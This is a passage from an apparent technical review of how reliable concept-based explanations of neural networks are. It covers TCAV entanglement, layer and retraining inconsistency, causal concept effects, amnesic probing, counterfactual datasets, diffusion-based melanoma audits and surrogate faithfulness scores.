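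The test computes the cosine similarity between the CAVs for each pair of concepts. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first version, slightly positive in the second and close to the maximum in the third. Colours that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a CAV for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

Entanglement also changed the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", where colour is irrelevant, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers in the first version. In the second, red did too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. Red could still have made a small contribution, but the shift in the "red" CAV towards triangles is enough to explain the score.

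The same test cast doubt on the melanoma probes. When the researchers used "absent" images for comparison, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with every other concept. Yet the probes' TCAV scores looked convincing with both sets of comparison images, even though some probes were barely better than chance. Atypical and irregular findings had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were similar across layers.

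Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores. They suggest that the CAVs for opposite concepts are similar because they share the same comparison images. Each CAV would then point partly from "no vessels" to "vessels". Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would remove this shared part. Irregular findings are also more common in melanoma, which could explain why even inaccurate probes gave the expected scores. Lucieri and colleagues' melanoma study used many of the same labels, so it needs this check too.

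Researchers can compute the similarities without further labels, but disputed labels make them hard to interpret. Suppose one activation encodes whether a network is present and another encodes whether it is typical. The difference in means from images without a network is (1, 1) for typical networks and (1, −1) for atypical ones, and these two vectors have a similarity of 0. If raters swap the two labels in 30% of each group, the differences become (1, 0.4) and (1, −0.4), with a similarity of 0.72. The concepts now look entangled even though the classifier has not changed. Labels from the EASY readers, who often gave the same area of network different names, could produce this pattern.

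### Dependence on position

A CAV with a separate weight for each activation may represent a concept only in one part of the image. To check this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's weights in the layer's spatial grid and compute the length of the weight vector at each position. Similar lengths across the grid suggest that position does not matter. When they trained a CAV on images with stripes only on the left, the longest vectors were on the left.

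Such CAVs can also show whether a classifier treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while scores for stripes on the right often did not differ from those of random directions.

In the melanoma network, the CAVs for clinical findings had their largest values in the centre, where the lesion is. The map for dark borders had high values only at the top, even though dark borders can appear on other sides. Randomly flipping the training images made the probes for all three non-medical features more accurate, although the map for dark borders changed little. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped each position's contribution to a probe's output and found a less obvious problem. Probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly because sky there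 shows the photograph was taken outdoors.

The maps require only the labels that trained the CAV. Random errors in those labels make the maps noisier, but consistent errors can make them misleading. If dermatologists overlook irregular networks near the edge of a lesion, the CAV will give more weight to the centre, even if the classifier responds to irregular networks everywhere.

### Differences between layers and between runs

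An analyst has to choose a layer to probe, and the choice can decide the result. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first, passed on to the later layer, has the same effect there as a step along the second:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Here, a is the earlier layer's activations, v₁ and v₂ are the two CAVs, and f computes the later layer from the earlier one. The researchers prove that this can hold for all inputs only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with each step of v₁. Neural networks are unlikely to have that form. In a network trained on photographs, the CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers were closer to consistent than random CAVs were, but a mismatch remained even when the researchers optimised the second CAV for consistency.

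This can reverse a TCAV score. In one Elements network, crosses appeared to raise the output for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, even though probes detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues use

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above that of random CAVs) − 1|

If three of four layers are above and one is below, the value is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for photographs. Layers split evenly in 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for photographs, and 23% of values for Elements and 14% for photographs were 0.5 or lower. For rulers in the melanoma images, the estimated effect was positive at one layer and negative at another, while the probes' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

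Scores also vary when an analyst repeats the test on the same layer with new random images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. In their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score did not always fall as the number of images increased.

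Wenkmann and Garreau suggest that the cause is images with directional derivatives close to zero. If an image's derivative varies between −0.1 and 0.1 from run to run, using more random images might narrow the range to −0.01 to 0.01. The sign would still change about half the time, and so would the image's contribution to the TCAV score. They therefore recommend averaging the score over several runs of moderate size, and using one large set of random images only when the direction itself matters.

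Neither check needs labels beyond those used to fit the CAVs, but disputed labels affect them differently. If raters' errors correlate with skin tone, the CAV will tilt more in layers that encode skin tone strongly, so the layers may give different results. The analysis of repeated runs keeps the concept images fixed, so it omits variation between raters, which an analyst could add by refitting the CAV with each rater's labels.

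### Retrained classifiers for atrial fibrillation

The tests so far each examine one trained network. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) asked whether TCAV results hold when the same network is retrained. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of heart recordings. It had an AUC of 0.976 on new patients. The data came from 84 recordings, each about a day long.

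Clinicians did not have to label the concepts by eye. The researchers computed three concepts from the beat and rhythm annotations in the database:

- irregular timing, the variability of the time between heartbeats
- ectopic beats, the share of abnormal beats in a window
- distance to a rhythm change, the time between a window and the nearest switch between rhythms

The researchers probed three concepts in three layers each and fitted 200 CAVs for each of the nine concept-layer pairs, using different samples of windows. Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for it might just separate atrial fibrillation from other rhythms. They therefore refitted every CAV using only windows without atrial fibrillation. This changed three of the nine results. In the final layer, for example, the effect of irregular timing switched from negative to positive.

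The researchers then trained four more copies of the network with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, and repeated the controlled analysis. They counted a result as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction in all five networks. They counted it as reversed if it was significant in the original network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other. In the table, brackets mark results that were not significant.

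| Concept | Layer | Original network | Four retrained networks | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + + + + | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − + + (+) | Reversed |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−) + (−) + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + + + + | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − + + + | Reversed |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−) + + + | Inconclusive |
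| Distance to a rhythm change | Early | + | − − − + | Reversed |
| Distance to a rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − − − − | Replicated |
| Distance to a rhythm change | Final | − | (+) − + + | Reversed |

The published count is three pairs replicated, four reversed and two inconclusive. But one of the replications doesn't meet the study's own rule, because distance to a rhythm change had no significant effect in the middle layer of the original network. Under that rule, two pairs replicated and three were inconclusive.

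The nine pairs are also not independent tests. Irregular timing and ectopic beats have the same sign in 14 of the 15 comparisons. An ectopic beat often comes early, which disturbs the timing, and ectopic beats may have caused much of the irregularity that remained after the researchers removed atrial fibrillation. The two concepts may therefore be entangled, so the two clear replications could be a single finding.

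A reversal may occur because the networks use the concept differently, or because the CAVs follow different mixtures of features in different networks. The verdicts also don't reflect the size of each effect. With 200 CAVs per test, a small difference from random directions can be statistically significant, and small effects are more likely to change sign.

Defining a concept exactly did not make its TCAV result stable. An analyst who examined only the original network would have reported four significant effects that were reversed in other copies of the network. Jennah and colleagues caution that five copies of one architecture, trained on one dataset, are enough to show that such reversals happen, but not to estimate how often.

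Retraining tests are less sensitive to label error than most of the other tests, because all the networks share the same labels. Errors in those labels could still contribute to reversals if they make the CAV a mixture of features that each network weighs differently. Even a computed concept, such as the distance to a rhythm change, depends on where an annotator marked the change. Consistent label errors can also produce the same misleading result in every network. If dermatologists miss erythema on dark skin, five skin classifiers might give the same TCAV score because all five CAVs partly encode light skin.

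## Experiments that test reliance against a known answer

Researchers can test reliance directly by changing a concept and checking whether the output changes. They can also test an explanation method on classifiers they trained to detect a chosen concept, so that they know the correct explanation in advance.

### Association and causal effect

Two concepts that often occur together are easy to confuse in an explanation. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bicycle classifier whose training photographs often show bicycles and cars together. Even if the classifier ignores the cars, so that erasing them would not change its output, its bicycle output would still be higher on average for photographs with cars, because those photographs are more likely to contain bicycles.

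To separate the two, they define

causal concept effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means adding the concept to the image and changing nothing else. Without "do", the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't.

Goyal and colleagues tested the difference on images of a single bar. The network classified each bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. The researchers could recolour any bar exactly, so they knew colour's causal effect on the network's output. In one training set, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The trained network still did not use colour, yet colour had a TCAV score of 1.0. The table gives results for other training sets.

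| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | Causal effect of colour | Difference without "do" | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TCAV gave the same score of 1.0 to a network that ignored colour and to one that relied on it heavily. The first network should have shown no consistent effect in either direction.

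The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as typical and atypical pigment networks. To add an atypical network, an experimenter must replace either bare skin or a typical network. A classifier that responds equally to both types of network would react to the first change but not the second.

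### Editing the input

Cutting and pasting works for objects with clear outlines, such as the insertion tubes in the gastrointestinal study. A pigment network runs through the lesion, so researchers need another way to add or remove it.

Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model that produces an image from a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers. Switching only the concept label gives a pair of images on which to test the classifier. However, the generator learns from the same photographs as the classifier, with the same correlations between objects, so it may also produce a car when given a bicycle label.

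The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the image pairs are made. In one test, the researchers pasted an object into 99% of bathroom scenes and 1% of shower scenes, and the object's true effect on the classifier was 0.69. The estimate was 0.65 when the generator produced both images of each pair, but 0.35 when it started from a real photograph and produced only the altered version.

Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks for cases where nobody knows a concept's true effect. The class itself, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and a label assigned at random should have none. On a set of coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, but they can pass both and still be wrong.

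Some edits don't need a generator. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) raised the contrast of all cancerous images in a set of lymph-node slides, so that a network trained on them could use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the output changed. In an early layer, the directional derivatives that TCAV uses had no significant correlation with these changes (rank correlation −0.09). The correlation was 0.85 for a variant that takes a larger step along the CAV and recomputes the output. In three later layers, TCAV ordered 68% to 70% of image pairs correctly, compared with 83% to 91% for the variant and 50% for guessing. The gradient can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of a real change even when the CAV is sound.

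### Removing a direction from the activations

Researchers can also leave the input alone and erase the concept inside the network. If v is a CAV of length 1 and a is the list of activations, then

a′ = a − (a · v)v

has no component along v. Other directions may still carry the concept, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat the step. They train a probe, remove the directions it uses, train another probe on what remains, and stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measure how much worse the network performs its task.

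They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words, using grammatical properties of those words. Before they removed anything, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
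| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase in BERT's representations quite well, but removing that information did no harm. They suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but one clear exception is enough to show that a model does not necessarily rely on information a probe can decode.

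The last row shows how removal can mislead. The layer has only 768 activations, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all its information, and removing random directions does almost as much damage. Removal can also take out other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, the researchers gave the network the removed labels as an extra input and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had also removed other information.

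Biased concept labels would cause the same problem. In the erythema example, missed cases on dark skin tilted the CAV to (0.98, −0.20). The second activation is 1 for dark skin. Suppose a classifier ignores erythema and its output falls by 1 when the second activation rises by 1. An image of erythema on light skin has activations (1, 0). Removing the CAV leaves (0.04, 0.20), so the output falls by 0.20, and the classifier appears to rely on erythema. Removing random directions would probably not expose the error, since few of them would affect skin tone as much. Giving back the erythema labels might expose it, because the labels would not fully restore the information about skin tone.

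### Counterfactual texts written by people

A third option is to have people write the altered inputs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to rewrite restaurant reviews so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise changed and everything else stayed the same. This expanded the dataset from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. The known answer is the difference between a classifier's outputs for two versions of a review, and an explanation method has to predict that difference.

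Five workers labelled each text for every aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, at least three workers chose the label the editor had aimed for. Workers disagreed more about the overall rating, which had a majority for only 88% of texts. If any version of a review lacked a majority label, the researchers put all versions of that review in the training set, so the test set contains only texts with a majority label.

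The rewritten reviews also let researchers compare how much a classifier and people rely on each concept. Changing the food from bad to good raised a BERT classifier's rating by 1.90 stars and the workers' rating by 1.84. The same change in service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98. The classifier apparently gave service more weight than the workers did. A check against human expectations would not reveal this difference, because anyone would expect good service to raise a rating.

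Abraham and colleagues then tested TCAV and five other explanation methods against a crude baseline. The baseline finds a different review that already has the desired combination of verdicts and uses the classifier's output on that review as its prediction. It performed best overall, and TCAV did not come first on any of the three error measures. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because it used information about which change the editor had made and TCAV did not. But the removal method behind amnesic probing tied with the baseline at predicting the direction of the change, also without this information.

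Human checks of the edits would work less well for disputed clinical findings. Suppose an artist correctly adds an atypical pigment network to a set of images, and five raters with a sensitivity of 0.7 vote on each image. The majority would miss the network in 16% of the images. Dropping these images, as in CEBaB, would leave mainly the obvious networks, so the test would not show whether a classifier relies on subtle ones.

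### An image generator for the 7-point checklist

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) edited dermoscopic images with a diffusion model and then tested the whole procedure on classifiers with known targets. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each finding on the 7-point checklist, steer the process.

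The researchers call each number a knob. To audit a classifier, they turn one knob from 0 to 1 and keep the starting noise, the intended overall colour and the other six knobs fixed. They measure the effect as the average change in the classifier's raw melanoma score. They start from four settings of the other knobs, called bases. Two bases use values from real benign lesions and real melanomas, and two use artificial prototypes of each class.

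The generator was trained on images from ISIC 2020, a collection of 33,126 dermoscopic images. The collection has no expert labels for the checklist, so two neural networks trained on the Derm7pt labels predicted them.

- CBM-A, a concept bottleneck model, labelled the images that trained the generator. Its mean AUC against the Derm7pt experts was 0.82.
- CBM-B, which the researchers trained separately, judged whether the generated images showed the intended findings. Its mean AUC was 0.85.

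For both figures, a finding counts as present whether it is regular or irregular. CBM-B's AUC for distinguishing atypical from typical pigment networks in PH² was only 0.58. The "pigment network" in this study may therefore be closer to "any network" than to the atypical network that suggests melanoma.

At first, about 80% of the generated prototype images had an overall colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Adjusting the starting noise reduced that share to between 7% and 13%. Without this correction, a classifier might have reacted to the unusual colours.

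The knobs also interfered with one another. Rahman and colleagues call a knob target-dominant if it raises CBM-B's score for its own finding more than any other knob does. The knobs for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression structures were target-dominant, but each also changed other findings. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised CBM-B's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its score for a blue-whitish veil by 7.2. Any effect of this knob is therefore a response to several changes at once.

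### Quartile controls and matched controls

To test whether the audit could identify what a classifier had learned, the researchers trained positive controls. The first two, one for pigmentation and one for a blue-whitish veil, learned to separate the quarter of images with the highest CBM-A score for the finding from the quarter with the lowest. Under a rule fixed beforehand, a control passed if its target knob had the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of the four bases. The pigmentation control met this criterion in all four bases, and the veil control met it in none.

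The veil control had learned blood vessels and pigmentation more than the veil itself. CBM-A found hardly any veils in ISIC 2020. The median veil score was 0.0004, and only 41 of the 33,126 images reached 0.5, so the "top quarter" was mostly images without a veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in blood vessels and −1.12 in pigment network. In the audit, the vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised the control's output by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil knob.

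So the audit may have described this classifier fairly well and failed because the expected answer was wrong. But the veil knob was not target-dominant, so the audit might have failed even with a good control.

For the next set, the researchers paired each high-scoring image with a low-scoring one that had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six findings. The two images in each pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.16 in any other finding. The researchers trained four controls for each target-dominant finding, three with ResNet-50 and one with a vision transformer. The audit identified the target in all 16 controls.

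The four controls for each finding use the same images and differ only in their architecture or random starting point, so the result is evidence about four findings more than about 16 separate cases. The researchers also chose this design after seeing the first one fail, although they fixed the new rule before running the new tests.

We know what a control network was trained to predict, but not how it makes its predictions. A network trained on pigmentation scores might only measure how dark the lesion is. If the edit meant to change pigmentation also darkens the lesion, the audit will identify pigmentation as the concept the network uses and pass the test. This result shows that the edit changes something the network responds to, but calling that feature pigmentation still depends on the labels.

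### TCAV on the same controls

Rahman and colleagues ran their own version of TCAV on the same 16 matched controls, and it identified the target in 11. It failed on one of the twelve ResNet-50 controls and all four vision transformers, so most of its disadvantage comes from the vision transformers. The TCAV implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, failed on all three matched controls they tried. TCAV results also varied more than the audit's when they retrained a classifier from a different random starting point. The average rank correlation between concept effects before and after retraining was 0.32 for TCAV and 0.88 for the audit.

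A plain regression of each classifier's output on CBM-B's concept scores also found the target in all 16 cases. This is only weak evidence for the method, because regression is unreliable when concepts are correlated, and the matching had removed most of the correlation.

In the last convolutional layer of two architectures, every TCAV run gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. This follows from what comes after that layer. Let A(c, p) be the activation of channel c at position p, with P positions in all. The rest of the network averages each channel over the positions and takes a weighted sum:

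output = b + Σ w(c) × [Σ A(c, p)] / P

where the outer sum runs over channels, the inner sum runs over positions, and b is a constant.

1. The derivative of the output with respect to A(c, p) is w(c)/P. It does not contain any activation, so it is the same for every image.
2. For a CAV with one entry v(c) per channel, moving every position along the CAV changes the output at the rate Σ w(c)v(c), or w · v. This is also the same for every image.
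3. If w · v is positive, all images count towards the TCAV score and it is 1. If w · v is negative, none do and it is 0.

For example, with weights (3, −2) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), w · v is 0.2 and the score is 1. Rotating the CAV by 7 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), changes w · v to about −0.2 and the score to 0. The same holds for a CAV with a separate entry for each position, as in Captum, where 96% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues noted in 2021 that a fixed CAV has the same effect on every input when the rest of the network is linear.

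Averaging over 20 runs can hide this. A mean score of 0.75 could be misread as three-quarters of the melanomas responding to the concept, when 15 of the 20 probes happened to give a positive w · v. At such a layer, w · v is more informative than the TCAV score because it includes the size of the effect. In earlier layers the gradient usually differs between images, so the score from a single run can fall between 0 and 1.

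### Circular passes and the second label source

TCAV passed the veil control, which the audit had failed, because the same labels defined both the probe and the control. Both were trained on images with the highest CBM-A veil scores. If both sets of images contained few veils and many visible vessels, the probe and the control would both respond to vessels, and TCAV would show a match.

The veil may have contributed little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a layer encodes veil, vessels and network in three separate activations, and both the probe and the control follow the differences between the quartile groups, which are 0.33 for veil, 1.22 for vessels and −1.12 for network. The probe's direction would then match the control's weights perfectly, but the veil would account for only 4% of the squared length of either.

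A probe can also pass the test because it shares an error with the control, and clinicians' labels can introduce that error. If annotators miss erythema on dark skin, a control and a probe trained on their labels both respond partly to light skin. The probe then passes, and the test doesn't reveal the missed erythema.

The audit was open to a similar objection, because CBM-A had labelled the images used for both the generator and the matched controls. Rahman and colleagues therefore built new matched controls with labels from CBM-B. The audit found the target in all 12 controls for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation. They could not test the finding for regression structures, because only 37 of the required 50 training pairs were available.

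This addresses mistakes that only CBM-A makes. Suppose CBM-A mistook hairs for a pigment network. The generator's pigment-network knob would then add hairs, and a control labelled by CBM-A might respond to them. If CBM-B did not make the same mistake, a control labelled by CBM-B would not respond to the hairs, and the audit would probably fail.

The second source does not address mistakes in the Derm7pt labels, since both models were trained on those labels. If the original annotator often called a typical network atypical, both models may have learned to do so. The two sets of controls were also not perfectly balanced, as pairs that matched according to one model differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in other findings according to the other. A stronger test would use different images, with controls labelled by dermatologists who had no part in Derm7pt.

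### Permuted-label classifiers

An explanation method should also find little when a classifier had no real pattern to learn. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, and its largest response to any knob was 0.09, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. The ratio of 0.02 was well within their limit of 0.25, but the shuffled-label classifier's outputs also barely varied between real images. When the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its outputs, the ratio rose to 0.47, well above the limit.

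They therefore trained 17 more classifiers and used all 18 as a baseline. In these, 13% of the combinations of knob and base had a "positive and significant" effect, though at most 2.5% should have one by chance. Four of the 18 would have passed the rule for positive controls as pigmentation detectors.

The statistical test checks whether one particular classifier responds consistently when an attribute of the generated images is adjusted, and a network trained on shuffled labels can do that. Suppose such a network's output rises by an average of 0.02 across 64 generated sequences, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean is then 3.2 standard errors from zero, although the network has learned nothing about melanoma and may just be reacting to darker images.

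Pfau and colleagues found a related problem with the t-test in TCAV. They chose concept-class pairs with no obvious connection, such as colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark", and the t-test gave a significant result in every layer. They then compared TCAV-style scores from their larger-step method with scores from probes trained on shuffled concept labels instead, and no effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The shuffled concept labels provide a baseline for the probe, and shuffled diagnoses can do the same for the classifier.

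A better statistic for the melanoma audit was the target knob's effect minus the largest effect of any other knob, divided by the spread of the classifier's outputs. This margin exceeded that of every permuted-label classifier in all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vessel controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls. It was close to zero for regression structures, so the success of those controls in the first test looks fragile. The margin needs a fresh test because the researchers devised it after seeing the results.

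### Responses of the melanoma classifiers

Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020. The average increase was 3.12, enough to raise a predicted probability of 10% to about 72%. The same knob had an average effect of 4.01 in six classifiers trained on HAM10000, another collection of dermoscopic images. Relative to the spread of outputs, the effect averaged 1.01 in the first six ISIC classifiers and 0.23 in the permuted-label classifiers. However, the top 5% of the permuted-label classifiers had effects of 0.88 or more, so the two groups are not far apart.

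Much of this response may be to colour. The researchers fitted a regression that divided each effect among the measured changes in the images. Changes in colour accounted for 0.38 to 1.40 of the pigmentation knob's effect, depending on the classifier, about as much as the change in pigmentation itself (0.38 to 1.38). The veil accounted for at most 18%, although it changed a lot. All the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the output, so unmeasured features may matter more.

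A knob can also hide a classifier's reliance on a finding if it changes other findings at the same time. The vessel knob had an average effect of only 0.29 in the first six ISIC classifiers. According to the regression, the change in vessels raised the melanoma score by 0.40 to 1.25, but the knob also reduced other findings, which lowered the score by 0.12 to 0.77.

The pigment-network knob had almost no average effect (0.05), but this does not show that the classifiers ignored atypical networks. If the knob mostly added a network without making it irregular, even a classifier that relied on irregularity would have changed its output very little. Dermatologists could have settled whether the networks looked irregular by examining the images, but none did.

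### Dermatologists' names for the changes

Rahman and colleagues report that DeGrave and colleagues worked in the opposite order, first generating altered versions of skin images to audit five dermatology classifiers, then having dermatologists name what had changed. The classifiers responded to pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

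This approach can reveal features that are not on any list, whereas the melanoma audit can adjust only seven features, none of which represents the texture of healthy skin. Its names for features also depend on what experts see in the images, not on a neural network's predictions. However, the melanoma audit used controls with known targets, which help show whether the method can find what a classifier has learned.

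Experts may also disagree when naming a change. Two dermatologists might look at the same pair of images and call the change "a more atypical network" and "darker pigmentation". Even if they agreed on a name, the most visible change might not be the one that affected the output. A combined study could show generated pairs to several dermatologists without telling them which setting had been changed, measure their agreement, and keep only the pairs in which most of them saw the intended change and no other. It would still have to rule out effects from changes too subtle for dermatologists to notice.

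### Faithfulness scores from surrogate models

Some researchers measure faithfulness without changing the input. They build a surrogate, a model that computes an output from the explanation alone, and check how closely it reproduces the classifier's output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) shows that a complex surrogate can give a bad explanation a good score.

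They tested three ways of scoring explanations on a network that classifies everyday photographs. The perfect explanation was a copy of the network's final layer, with the right directions and the right importance for each. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. The table gives the error in the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

| Explanation | Surrogate with an extra trained network | Surrogate that rebuilds the activations | Linear surrogate |
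|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random importances | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Random directions and importances | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The first surrogate did best with random directions, predicting the same class as the original network for 98% of images. Random directions probably still carried much of the layer's information, which an extra network with a million parameters could extract. The second surrogate did not use the importances at all, so randomizing them did not affect its score.

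Kumar and Ahuja propose the linear surrogate, which multiplies each concept's strength by its stated importance and adds up the results. This is roughly the calculation a reader of the explanation would do. None of seven existing methods was faithful by this measure. The lowest probability error was 0.195, and one method that nearly always predicted the right class had an error of 0.63.

They reject tests that delete concepts and measure how far the output falls, for reasons that also apply to amnesic probing. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may remove other concepts with it. The altered activations may be unlike any that a real image produces, so the network's response to them may reveal little about how it treats real images.

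The study covers methods that discover their own concepts, and only in a network's final layer, so it does not directly test probes for clinical findings. A low surrogate error would also not show that a direction represents the clinical finding it is named after. Even a very simple surrogate that receives concept labels as input can reproduce a network's answers just because the labels correlate with them. For the bar images in which 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars were red, the rule "red means horizontal" would reproduce about 90% of an accurate network's answers, although the network ignored colour.
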